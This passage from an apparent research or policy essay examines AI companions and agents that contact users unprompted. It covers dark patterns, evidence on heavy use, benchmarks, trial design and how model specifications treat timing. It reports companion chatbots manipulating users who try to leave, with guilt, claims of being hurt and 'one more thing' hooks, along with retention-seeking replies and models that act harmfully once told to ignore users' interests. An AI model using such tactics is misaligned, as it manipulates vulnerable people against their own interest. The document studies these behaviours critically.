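Parents have a firmer control. With a teenager's permission, they can link their account to the teenager's and set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Quiet hours do much more than silence notifications, because they prevent both the teenager from starting a conversation and ChatGPT from continuing one. They may also cut off a teenager who wants help at night. OpenAI also offers parents alerts when its systems detect possible signs of self-harm.

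Meta's equivalent lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see up to ten topics that the teenager asked Meta AI about in the past week, but not the messages themselves. From a list of topics, a parent could learn that a teenager has been asking about sleep, but not that the conversation took place at 3 a.m.

Less is public about how companies whose main product is companionship contact their users. By July 2025, Character.AI and Replika had experimented with chatbots that reach out to users and ask questions to keep them talking, SiliconANGLE reported. Character.AI was then facing a lawsuit alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Such a lawsuit can reveal internal records that researchers would not otherwise see. But even a complete record of one person's conversations can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had never messaged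 first.

### Designs that researchers call addictive

A dark pattern is an interface feature that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make. In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), Shen and Yoon described four such patterns in chatbots: unpredictable variation in answers, immediate display of answers, notifications, and empathetic and agreeable answers. Immediate display and notifications concern delivery, while the other two concern what the chatbot writes.

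Shen and Yoon identified the patterns by relating features of chatbot interfaces to research on addiction. This method can generate hypotheses about which features might cause harm, but it doesn't measure whether they do. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, published a longer taxonomy of 37 dark patterns in May 2026. Such lists help regulators and designers know what to look for, but a longer list is not evidence of a bigger problem, since one harmful feature that everyone encounters could matter more than 30 rare ones.

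After someone has opened many alerts from a companion chatbot and found kind messages, the sound of an alert may make them want to open the app before they know what the message says. If so, people should respond more readily to the alerts as the weeks pass, at least while the messages remain rewarding.

The prompts from HeartSteps and Duolingo instead lost their effect with repetition. But acting on those prompts took effort, such as going for a walk, whereas a companion's message offers conversation straight away and can vary each time. An operator could test whether alerts become a learned trigger or lose their effect by tracking how quickly people open them over their first three months. If people became slower to open them, that would be evidence against a learned trigger for most people, although the average could hide a minority who respond more and more.

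The evidence on immediate display is stronger, though it covers only single conversations. In the French chatbot arena, more people kept talking after a fast start, but visitors judged a text more harshly when it appeared all at once. People can evidently keep using a fast chatbot without thinking its answers are better. This is a reason not to treat longer conversations as proof of satisfaction. The finding isn't evidence of addiction either, since most people prefer tools that respond quickly.

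### Heavy use and wellbeing

The largest body of evidence about harm concerns how much people use chatbots, regardless of what prompted them to. In a four-week experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

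The assigned conditions had no significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever condition they were in, had worse outcomes.

The first of these results comes from random assignment, so it is evidence about cause and effect. With 327 people in each of three groups, a comparison between two kinds of voice or text could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it could miss smaller ones. The experiment also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. The result about heavy use is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't assign people to use the chatbot more.

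Such a correlation can be strong even if the chatbot makes no one lonelier. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 150 of them become heavy users because they want company. Of the 700 who are not lonely, 100 become heavy users for other reasons. Then 60% of the 250 heavy users are lonely, compared with 20% of the 750 light users, which makes heavy users three times as likely to be lonely.

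Measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier by the fourth week, and their starting score wouldn't predict either change.

The same problem affects *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2025 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. But people with smaller social networks were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so isolation may have led to the chatbot use, as in the made-up example. Even though the survey doesn't settle the cause, it helps identify who is at risk. An operator deciding whom to message needs to know that its keenest users may include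 many isolated people.

Some people are convinced that a chatbot has harmed them, and their accounts deserve attention even though they can't establish cause. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon* (2026), Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts in which users described addictive use, and found three types: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot for companionship, and asking it one question after another to gain knowledge. Users linked their dependence to how easily they could get exactly what they wanted.

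These posts come from people who already saw their use as a problem and chose to write about it, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do offer a clue about whether notifications drive heavy use. If people are drawn to a chatbot because it gives them whatever they ask for within seconds, they may open it many times a day without any notification. Turning off alerts would do little for them, and slower replies or a limit they set themselves might do more. But people may not mention an alert that prompted them to open the app, since it is less memorable than the conversation that followed. A researcher could ask heavy users to share their phone's notification log and count how many sessions began within a minute of an alert.

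Randomized trials have so far produced less alarming results than surveys. The companion trial described earlier, for example, found no significant effect on loneliness. But it required participants to chat for at least 10 minutes a day, which is probably far below the use that worries people, and no ethical trial could require five hours a day. Evidence on very heavy use will therefore have to come mainly from people who chose it, or from experiments in which researchers help heavy users cut down and check whether they feel better.

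### From a message to harm

For unprompted messages to harm people through heavy use, the messages must increase use, and the extra use must lower wellbeing. Messages might also affect people directly, for example by waking them or by making them feel remembered. If these effects simply add up, then

effect of contact on wellbeing = a × b + c

where a is the extra daily use that the messages cause, b is the change in wellbeing from each extra minute of use, and c is the direct effect of the messages.

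The studies of heavy use examine only *b*, and because people chose how much to chat, they show only a correlation. None of them randomised whether a chatbot wrote first, so they estimate neither *a* nor *c*. ComPeer's one-week study and the trials that silenced whole phones can't establish *a*, the effect of contact on use, either. For a deployed companion chatbot, *a* could be large, or it could be close to zero because the heaviest users open the app anyway.

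An operator could estimate b, the effect of use on wellbeing, by randomly sending follow-ups to half of its eligible users, then dividing the messages' effect on wellbeing by their effect on use. Researchers call this an encouragement design, because the message encourages use without requiring it. The division gives the right answer only if c, the messages' direct effect on wellbeing, is zero. If a message at 1 a.m. wakes people up, the lost sleep would be counted as an effect of chatting. Sending messages only in the afternoon would reduce this problem, but some people might still feel better or worse just from hearing from the chatbot.

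Even the total effect would be hard to detect. Suppose follow-ups add three minutes of use a day, each extra minute lowers wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, and the messages have no direct effect. Wellbeing would then fall by a total of 0.03 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Few universities could recruit that many, but Meta or OpenAI easily could, and they already have the software to send messages to some users and withhold them from others.

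An average drop of 0.03 standard deviations could include serious harm to a small share of users. For example, 98% of users might be unaffected while the other 2% drop by 1.5 standard deviations. A trial that reported only the average couldn't distinguish this from a small drop for everyone. Researchers would need to decide in advance which groups to examine separately. Based on the Character.AI survey, they might start with people who have little support from others and use the chatbot intensively.

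## Whether text-based tests can detect effects of timing and contact

In most tests for harmful chatbot behaviour, researchers collect a model's replies and a judge, usually another language model, scores them. Call the transcript x and its score S(x). If two products have identical transcripts but one sends its messages at 3 p.m. and the other at 1 a.m., they get the same score, because the score depends only on x. The effect of delivery on users, Y(x, d1) − Y(x, d0) in the earlier notation, can be large, small or zero without changing S(x). A better judge would not help, because the transcript doesn't contain the necessary information about delivery.

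In the French chatbot arena, visitors preferred the same text far more often when it streamed than when it appeared all at once, but any score based on the text alone would be the same for both.

This argument holds only if the two products have the same transcripts and those transcripts contain nothing about delivery. In practice, either condition can fail.

### Traces of delivery in a transcript

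How and when a message is delivered changes what people write. In the arena, visitors were less likely to ask a second question when the first word of a reply was slow to appear, so a slow product will tend to have shorter conversations. Someone woken by a message at 1 a.m. might reply, "Do you know what time it is?" An analyst with thousands of real conversations from each product could notice such differences. Single-prompt tests contain no such evidence, because researchers write the user's message beforehand and nobody receives the reply.

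Even in real conversations, signs of these effects are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 people get a message at 1 a.m., 100 reply and five of them complain about the hour. The analyst sees complaints in 5% of the conversations and learns nothing about the other 900 people, some of whom may have woken up and been unable to get back to sleep. A user who writes "I can't sleep" may also have been awake before the message came. To tell, the analyst would need delivery data showing who got a message and when.

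A transcript preserves the order of messages. If the log includes AI-initiated messages, a judge can count them, and if it also includes times, a judge can penalize any sent at night. The score would cover part of delivery, but it would show only whether the product broke a rule about night-time messages, not whether anyone's phone made a sound.

A text test can also score timing if the model decides when to send a message. A tester could tell a model that it is 1:07 a.m. and that the user last wrote at 7 p.m. about an interview, then see whether the model writes a message or returns a code for sending nothing, as OpenClaw allows. This would test the model's judgement but not the operator's settings, such as how often the model runs.

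### Benchmarks of what chatbots write

The best-known tests of manipulative chatbot behaviour score replies to single prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used three of those models to judge whether each reply contained a dark pattern. One of its six categories, "user retention", is defined as fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, rather than as trying to bring people back. This pattern appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts designed to elicit it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

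Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover every dark pattern, such as nagging by models in mobile apps that send push notifications. They also could not systematically test the private instructions that companies give to models inside their products, where an operator might write its rules for unprompted messages.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts built from themes in 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one prompt, a user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. A judge labels behaviours in the reply that reinforce companionship, such as claiming human feelings, and behaviours that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human support. *INTIMA* defines "retention" as prolonging the conversation beyond what the user needs to know, for instance with follow-up questions. One model replied to the example prompt with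 "I'm here anytime". A judge can label that statement, but the test ends before any product could act on it.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses three judges instead of one to apply the INTIMA labels each time a simulated user discloses something during a conversation. This can show whether a model becomes clingier from one disclosure to the next, but the judges still see only the user's message and the reply.

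One benchmark does address unprompted contact, by penalising models that falsely claim they can initiate it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 simulated user messages, 500 for each of six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. For the behaviour "Maintain Social Boundaries", the simulated user proposes a relationship, such as having the chatbot as a partner or financial adviser. A model loses points if it agrees, or if it says it can do something it cannot, such as checking in with the user unprompted.

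"I'll check in with you tomorrow" is a false promise in an ordinary chat window, but it can be true in a product with scheduled messages. The important questions then are whether the user wants the message and when it arrives. The correct score therefore depends on the product as well as the text. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise a related problem with their test, since some people would think it appropriate for a chatbot built as a companion to accept that role.

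The test still reveals large differences between models, which would be useful to know for anyone choosing one for a companion app. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Sturgeon and colleagues say future work should prioritise interactions that span several turns and sessions, which their single messages can't represent.

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, launched HumaneBench to find out whether AI models protect human wellbeing (Rumage, 2025). The test has 800 scenarios and eight principles, including respect for the user's attention. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 10 began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore people's interests. An operator could give a model such an instruction without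 users seeing it.

Some HumaneBench scenarios include time by having the user describe hours of chatting. Models often encouraged these users to continue when they could have suggested a break. But a real user may never mention how long they have been chatting, and a model without a clock might not know. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by the developer of HumaneBench, calls the benchmark single-turn and says that finding out whether a model fosters dependence will require methods that track patterns over time.

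ImpactBench goes further by simulating whole conversations. One language model plays the user and another judges the transcript. It launched in October 2026, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues took 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and tested each in six scenarios on ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

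Longer conversations reveal behavior that single replies miss. In one, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended up writing the entire essay. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time in emotionally oriented conversations. These were stress tests, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also says the results describe particular model configurations, and that interfaces, memory and safeguards could change how a finished product behaves. Because the user is simulated, the tests can't measure how phone notifications affect people or whether they lose sleep.

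### Benchmarks of when to speak

Researchers who build proactive agents do test how well the agents decide whether to speak. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, in which an agent follows a stream of events, such as typing or the arrival of an email. At each event, the agent can propose a task or stay silent. Silence counts as correct when the user needs no help, so an agent can't get a perfect score by offering help every time.

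The researchers decided what counts as correct by showing annotators records of events and proposed tasks, and asking whether they would accept each proposal. They used 1,640 of these labelled records to train a judge model and 120 to test it. The trained judge matched the annotators' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, while GPT-4o without this training matched it only 50.8% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators in none of the cases where an agent had offered help that wasn't needed. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be a poor judge of whether an interruption is welcome.

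Even the trained judge measures predicted acceptance, and Lu and colleagues say they aim to maximise the rate at which users accept proposals. Acceptance is a reasonable guide when an agent offers to schedule a meeting, but someone might accept a conversation at 1 a.m. and regret it the next day, or dismiss a reminder they needed. The annotators also judged records of events, so the offers didn't interrupt anything they were doing. Predicted acceptance remains in use, for example in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026).

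*PRISM* (2026) handles part of this problem by estimating separately how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. An agent using this method can stay silent when it expects the user to accept an offer they don't need. It still has to predict need, which is hard to define for a companion's greeting.

Other benchmarks come closer to measuring what users themselves think. Wang and colleagues asked the people in each group chat when a message would have been welcome, but they measured timing in turns of conversation, which doesn't distinguish a two-second gap from a two-hour one. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) divides records of people's behaviour into moments when an assistant could either speak or stay silent, and measures how users perceive the assistant. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interrupting the user during a task and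 has people judge how burdensome the interruptions are, since two agents that interrupt equally often can demand different amounts of attention.

*From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) includes real time in its input. Its benchmark, ProVoice-Bench, has 1,182 samples for testing whether a voice agent steps in at the right time. The pauses between speakers average about 0.75 seconds in general conversation and 10 seconds in one special task. Results at this timescale are useful for a voice assistant but provide little evidence about whether an AI system should write to someone the next day. *ProactBench* (2026) scores unrequested suggestions within a ten-turn conversation but doesn't test whether the system should start a conversation.

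| Benchmark | Input | What it scores | Time | Notifications | Decision to write first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues | 660 single prompts | Six dark patterns in the reply | No | No, named as a possible gap | No |
| INTIMA, by Kaffee and colleagues | 368 single prompts | Reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries | No | No | No |
| HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues | 3,000 single simulated messages | Six behaviours that support human agency | No | No | Only as a false promise to check in |
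| HumaneBench, described by Rumage | 800 single-turn scenarios | Eight principles, including respect for attention | Only if the prompt mentions it | No | No |
| ImpactBench, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 48,540 simulated conversations | 809 metrics of helpful or harmful behaviour | Order of turns | No | No |
| *ProactBench* | Ten-turn simulated conversations | Unrequested suggestions within replies | Order of turns | No | No |
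| ProactiveBench, by Lu and colleagues | 233 test events from computer use and daily life | Predicted acceptance of an offer or of silence | Order of events | No | Yes |
| PITCH, by Wang and colleagues | Group chats and 384 prepared messages | Match with the moments participants preferred | Order of turns | No | Yes, within a chat |
| ProVoice-Bench, from *From Reactive to Proactive* | 1,182 voice samples | Whether to step in, and the quality of the response | Seconds | No | Yes, within a recording |

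The benchmarks for emotional dependence all test only how an AI replies to a user's messages. Benchmarks that let an agent write first mostly cover practical help, so neither kind tests an AI companion that messages a lonely person at night.

### Words that discourage leaving

Some pressure to keep chatting comes from a chatbot's wording, which text-based tests can detect. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

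Replies were manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Across these five apps, the total was 374 of 1,000 conversations (37.4%). The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the chatbot sound hurt or hinted at something the user would miss.

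An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 American adults sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies also kept people longer, with averages of 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

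The "one more thing" reply works partly because people have to write back to find out what the chatbot was going to say. The researchers' analysis points to curiosity and, for several tactics, anger as the reasons people stayed, rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that counted these extra messages as engagement would be including many from people who were trying to leave.

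Asking people for their opinion would have missed the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the "one more thing" reply, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 74 when the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm. People rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but apparently they didn't mind enough to want to stop using the app.

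This is good evidence that a text test can find something harmful, or at least unwanted. The tactic depends on coming right after a goodbye, and a transcript preserves that order. But De Freitas and colleagues varied the wording of messages sent at the same moment, whereas the French arena varied how the same words were delivered. If an app answered "Goodbye, have a good evening" and sent the "one more thing" line as a push notification ten minutes later, an audit that stops at the first reply, as De Freitas and colleagues' did, would miss the notification and pass the app.

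A chatbot's farewell score might be an easily obtained warning sign of heavy notification use, since a company that lets its chatbot beg users to stay may also send more notifications. Kran and colleagues found similar rates of dark patterns in models from the same developer, which suggests that company policy matters. But many operators rent their models, so a model's score may reveal little about the company that sends the alerts. Any link could also disappear once companies knew about the test, since rewriting farewells is easier than giving up notifications that bring people back. Comparing the six apps' farewells with the number of alerts they send would be a start, although six apps are too few to establish a pattern.

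### What a fuller test would record

Researchers can extend the farewell audit to find out what notifications an app sends. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts or fresh conversations so that an app's memory of one exchange would not affect the next. A notification audit would instead need accounts with a chat history, because an app may send unprompted messages only to people who have already chatted with it, as Meta's rules for its characters required. Researchers would have to chat from a test account for several days, then stop and leave the phone on for weeks while software recorded the time, text and channel of every alert.

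Researchers could test whom the app targets by creating pairs of accounts that are identical except that one mentions a divorce and the other a new garden. If the first account gets more messages, or later ones, that would suggest targeting that no collection of prompts would reveal. Researchers would need many pairs, because companies often test several versions of a product at once and any two accounts might get different ones.

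Test accounts show what an app sends but not how it affects people. They also don't show how often the model ran without sending a message. For that, researchers need the operator's logs, with an entry for each time the software ran the model and whether it sent a message. Suppose two companion apps each send one message a day, but one runs its model 48 times a day and the other runs it twice. The second model sends a message half the times it runs, so it would send far more if the operator ran it more often. Researchers should match these logs with records from users' phones, since users may not notice a silenced alert until morning.

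Measuring effects on people requires withholding some messages at random. Because a micro-randomised trial captures only quick reactions, a trial measuring sleep or dependence has to keep each person on one randomly assigned policy for months. One group could get the app's usual messages, another the same messages except those sent at night, and a third no unprompted messages. Comparing the first two groups would estimate the combined effect of getting messages at night and getting more messages. To measure the effect of timing alone, the second group would need to get the night-time messages the next afternoon.

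The trial should measure sleep and whether people were later glad to have received the messages, as well as how many people open the app. If night-time messages raise that number, they may have comforted people or merely woken them, and the additional data would help to distinguish these. The trial should collect both behaviour and opinions because, in the farewell experiments, either alone would have given the wrong impression of the "one more thing" reply.

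### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 40% of users open a companion app on a given day, and an operator wants to know whether unprompted messages raise this to 42%. A common formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. With p = 0.41 and δ = 0.02,

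n = 16 × 0.41 × 0.59 / 0.02² ≈ 9,700

The trial therefore needs about 19,400 people in two groups. Halving the difference to one percentage point would roughly quadruple that number.

This calculation uses one day of data per person. Recording app opens for 28 days gives more information, though less than 28 times as much, because people who open the app on Monday tend to open it on Tuesday too. If the correlation between any two days is 0.5, the number needed in each group falls to about 5,000. But studying a minority requires far more people. If 5% of users are socially isolated and the operator wants to detect a two-point rise among them in a single day, each group must contain about 194,000 users, unless the trial specifically recruits isolated people.

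The farewell experiment had about 194 people in each group. A trial of that size could reliably detect a rise in daily opens of about 14 points, but would almost certainly miss a rise of two points. De Freitas and colleagues paid each person $3 for one session. At that rate, a trial with 19,400 people would cost about $58,000 for the first day alone.

A large operator can run such a trial cheaply because it already has the users, the scheduler and the logs. A companion startup with 5,000 users could detect a rise of about four points in one day. A developer that only rents out its model can test when the model generates messages, but it can't withhold notifications that another company sends. Apple or Google could in principle delay alerts at random and count how often people open the app, although neither would see how often the model ran without generating a message.

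Outside researchers can build their own chatbot, as the ComPeer researchers did, or recruit volunteers who already use a companion app and ask some of them, chosen at random, to silence its alerts for a month. The second method tests a real product without the company's permission. But the unprompted messages would still appear inside the app, the volunteers would know which group they were in, and the researchers couldn't change when the messages were sent or what they said. Regulators have even less access to the scheduler, but they could require operators to provide trial results, for instance as part of a mandatory risk assessment such as California's.

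## What model specifications and company policies say about timing and contact

A company has to decide what counts as a good time to contact people before it can test whether its model does so at good times. The obvious place to record that decision is its model specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and reorganised it on October 29, 2026. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, on January 22, 2026.

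### Principles broad enough to cover a notification

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI reorganised the Spec because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. An agent deciding at 1 a.m. whether to message a user is often in that situation, since few users leave instructions about every kind of message.

The new Spec groups OpenAI's guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following social norms. Most people wouldn't phone an acquaintance at 1 a.m. to ask about an interview, so a model that follows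 social norms should probably hold the question until morning. But there are hardly any settled norms for AI agents yet. Some people text friends at any hour because they assume the phone is on silent, and a model could reasonably apply that norm instead.

Other parts of the Spec favour contact. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the old and new texts, reports that the model should check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want. An agent could use this to justify repeated alerts about things like cheaper flights or spare concert tickets. However, OpenAI also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. An agent therefore can't treat its expectation that someone will welcome a late message as their agreement to receive it.

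Newsroom America's list of changes includes no rule specifically about notifications, response latency or time of day, but the list is short and could have left out a minor one.

OpenAI's clearest commitment on engagement is in a section of its Model Spec titled "No other objectives". The version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025 barred models from pursuing goals of their own, such as revenue for OpenAI or self-preservation, but did not mention how long people stay. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the section as also covering the company's intention not to optimise responses for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

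This commitment fits notifications badly because it concerns responses and time on the site. A message nobody asked for is arguably not a response, and a notification may mainly affect how often people come back. A company that judges its product by return visits, as OpenAI does, could keep every visit short, send an alert each evening to prompt the next one, and still comply with the wording. Someone also has to decide which visits benefit the user, which is hard when companies haven't published the relevant trials.

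Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, gives the reasons for them, and is a crucial part of training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Training for character might work well for deciding when to contact users, because a considerate model could hold back a 1 a.m. message even in a product that didn't exist when Anthropic wrote the document. But outsiders would struggle to prove a breach, whereas anyone with the message log could check whether a model had broken a rule such as "no second follow-up".

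### What a model knows about delivery

The October 2025 Spec defines a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role (who it comes from), content and, where needed, a recipient, settings and a marker for the end of the model's turn, but it has no field for the time. OpenAI also told the model to consider the gap between messages when judging whether an earlier instruction still applies. The model can do that only if the surrounding software supplies the times in some other way.

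OpenAI acknowledges in the same version that, in products other companies build on its models, the model cannot determine how its output relates to what the end user sees. The model might write the same line about the interview whether the application shows it in an open chat, sends it as an alert or holds it in a queue until 1 a.m. Once the model ends its turn, the application controls when the model runs again.

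Suppose an operator's scheduler runs a personal agent at 1 a.m. with the instruction "Write one friendly line asking about tomorrow's interview," and the software sends the model's reply as a push notification. The model has followed an ordinary instruction from the operator (called the "developer" in OpenAI's documents), and nothing in the request indicated the hour. A document about model behaviour can govern the wording of this message but not the decision to send it, which the operator made when it set the timer.

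Telling the model the time would be of limited help unless the model could also stay silent. Under the 2025 text, a model may politely object to a request that goes against the user's interests, but at 1 a.m. probably nobody at the operator is reading. If the software forwards whatever the model writes, an objection such as "It's late, so I'd rather not write now" would itself light up the user's phone. The operator has to give the model a way to return nothing, like OpenClaw's NO_REPLY code. In Yang's design, a limit on silence can remove that option.

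### When the agent picks the moment

The specification has more effect if the operator runs the agent every 30 minutes and gives it a tool for sending notifications. Suppose the agent finds an email at 1:07 a.m. moving the interview from 10 a.m. to 8 a.m. The user is probably asleep and has to know by 6:30 to arrive on time.

Using the tool is an action by the model, so OpenAI's guidance on side effects can apply to it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models to favour "minimally disruptive" approaches for users and other people. Its examples of side effects included sending emails and deleting files, and it noted that even generating text can take up a user's time. Staying silent would let the user miss the interview, and waking them at 1:07 would disrupt them needlessly. The best moment is the agent's last check before 6:30, at 6:07.

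That answer depends on the operator's interval. If the agent ran every six hours, its checks would come at 1:07 and 7:07. Unless it could schedule a message in advance, it would have to wake the user in the middle of the night or tell them too late. A tester who saw only the 1:07 alert would blame the model for bad timing caused by the operator's settings.

The 2025 Spec also required an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, limits on tools and additional details. The form has no field for quiet hours or the number of messages per day, but a user could put both under additional details. OpenAI also wanted a good scope to prevent unnecessary interactions, by which it mainly meant clarifications and requests for approval. People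 who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically.

When the operator and the user want different amounts of contact, the outcome depends on whose instructions rank higher. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the operator's instructions and the user's instructions. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. In 2025 the guidance on side effects was at root level, so operators couldn't override it. The October 2026 update expanded the guidance but moved it to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

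Mowshowitz was sorry to see the move, but he also relayed an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The move could still affect contact, because the party that wants more messages is often the operator. If an operator explicitly tells an agent to message anyone who has been silent for two days, the guidance on disruption no longer takes priority over that instruction.

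### Rules that bind operators

Developers can also set conditions for the companies that use their models. OpenAI's usage policies set out how it expects people to use ChatGPT and its models. Such a condition could cover messages sent on a timer, because it would apply to the company whether or not the model controls the timing.

The Spec's red-line principles, which the October 2026 update left unchanged, limit what operators may do in every deployment of OpenAI's models. They prohibit using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. An operator that singles out lonely users and messages them at 1 a.m. because they answer at that hour may well violate these principles. An operator that sends everyone a cheerful daily reminder probably doesn't, even if it annoys many people. The principles are broad, so operators still make the ordinary decisions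 about frequency, hours and channel.

In 2025 OpenAI made further commitments for its own consumer products, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it only encouraged other operators to follow them. It preferred to give operators broad latitude, trusting that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive. Competition may discourage apps from refusing too much, but it is a weaker safeguard against sending too many messages, since the gain from sending fewer can take a long time to appear, as it did at Facebook.

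A model developer would also have trouble detecting a breach. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for violations of its usage policies, but other companies' apps send it only requests for text. The time of a request shows when the model wrote a message, but not when the user received it. An operator could generate a message at 3 p.m. and send it at 1 a.m., while an app that runs its model all night may be sending users nothing. Without delivery records from the operator, the developer would have to depend on complaints, leaks and audits with test phones. Meta's limit of one follow-up, which is much more specific than any of OpenAI's principles, became public through the press.

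### Whether a specification is the wrong place

A developer could reply that notifications don't belong in a model specification. OpenAI says its Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that users' experience also depends on features such as memory, and on monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI also tries to leave out implementation details that may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. A rule about phone alerts could soon be out of date, and a rule the model has no power to follow could give users false confidence.

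This reply is mostly right for messages sent on an operator's timer, but much weaker for an agent with a notification tool, which chooses when to write as well as what to write. OpenAI has already added rules to the Spec for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products changed. The Spec also contains promises about products, such as that OpenAI will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. A promise not to schedule ChatGPT's messages merely to bring people back would fit there too.

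Putting a rule on agents' contact decisions in the Spec would also have a practical benefit, because OpenAI would probably test it. OpenAI intends the Spec to be a complete list of high-level policies relevant to evaluation, and in March 2026 it released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible.

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. Because the spec was published, outsiders could at least see that this was a fault and not a design choice. Someone annoyed by an agent's messages will find it harder to argue that they are a fault if the developer has never published what it intended.

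### A sample clause on unprompted contact

Outsiders have drafted wording for model specifications before. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers a draft passage with the reasons for it and example responses. A clause on unprompted contact might read:

> Write to a user unprompted only if they have asked for that kind of message, or if waiting for them to return would probably be worse for them than the interruption. Unless they have chosen a time, write at the latest moment when the message will still be useful. Use the least disruptive channel that will reach them. If you don't know whether they are asleep, assume that a message at night will wake them. Never write just to bring them back or keep them talking. If they don't answer, don't write about the same thing again unless something important has changed. If they ask for less contact,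 no operator may require more, and you must not use another app or agent to get around their request.

The ban on workarounds is adapted from the 2026 Spec, under which, according to Mowshowitz, the model must not evade restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

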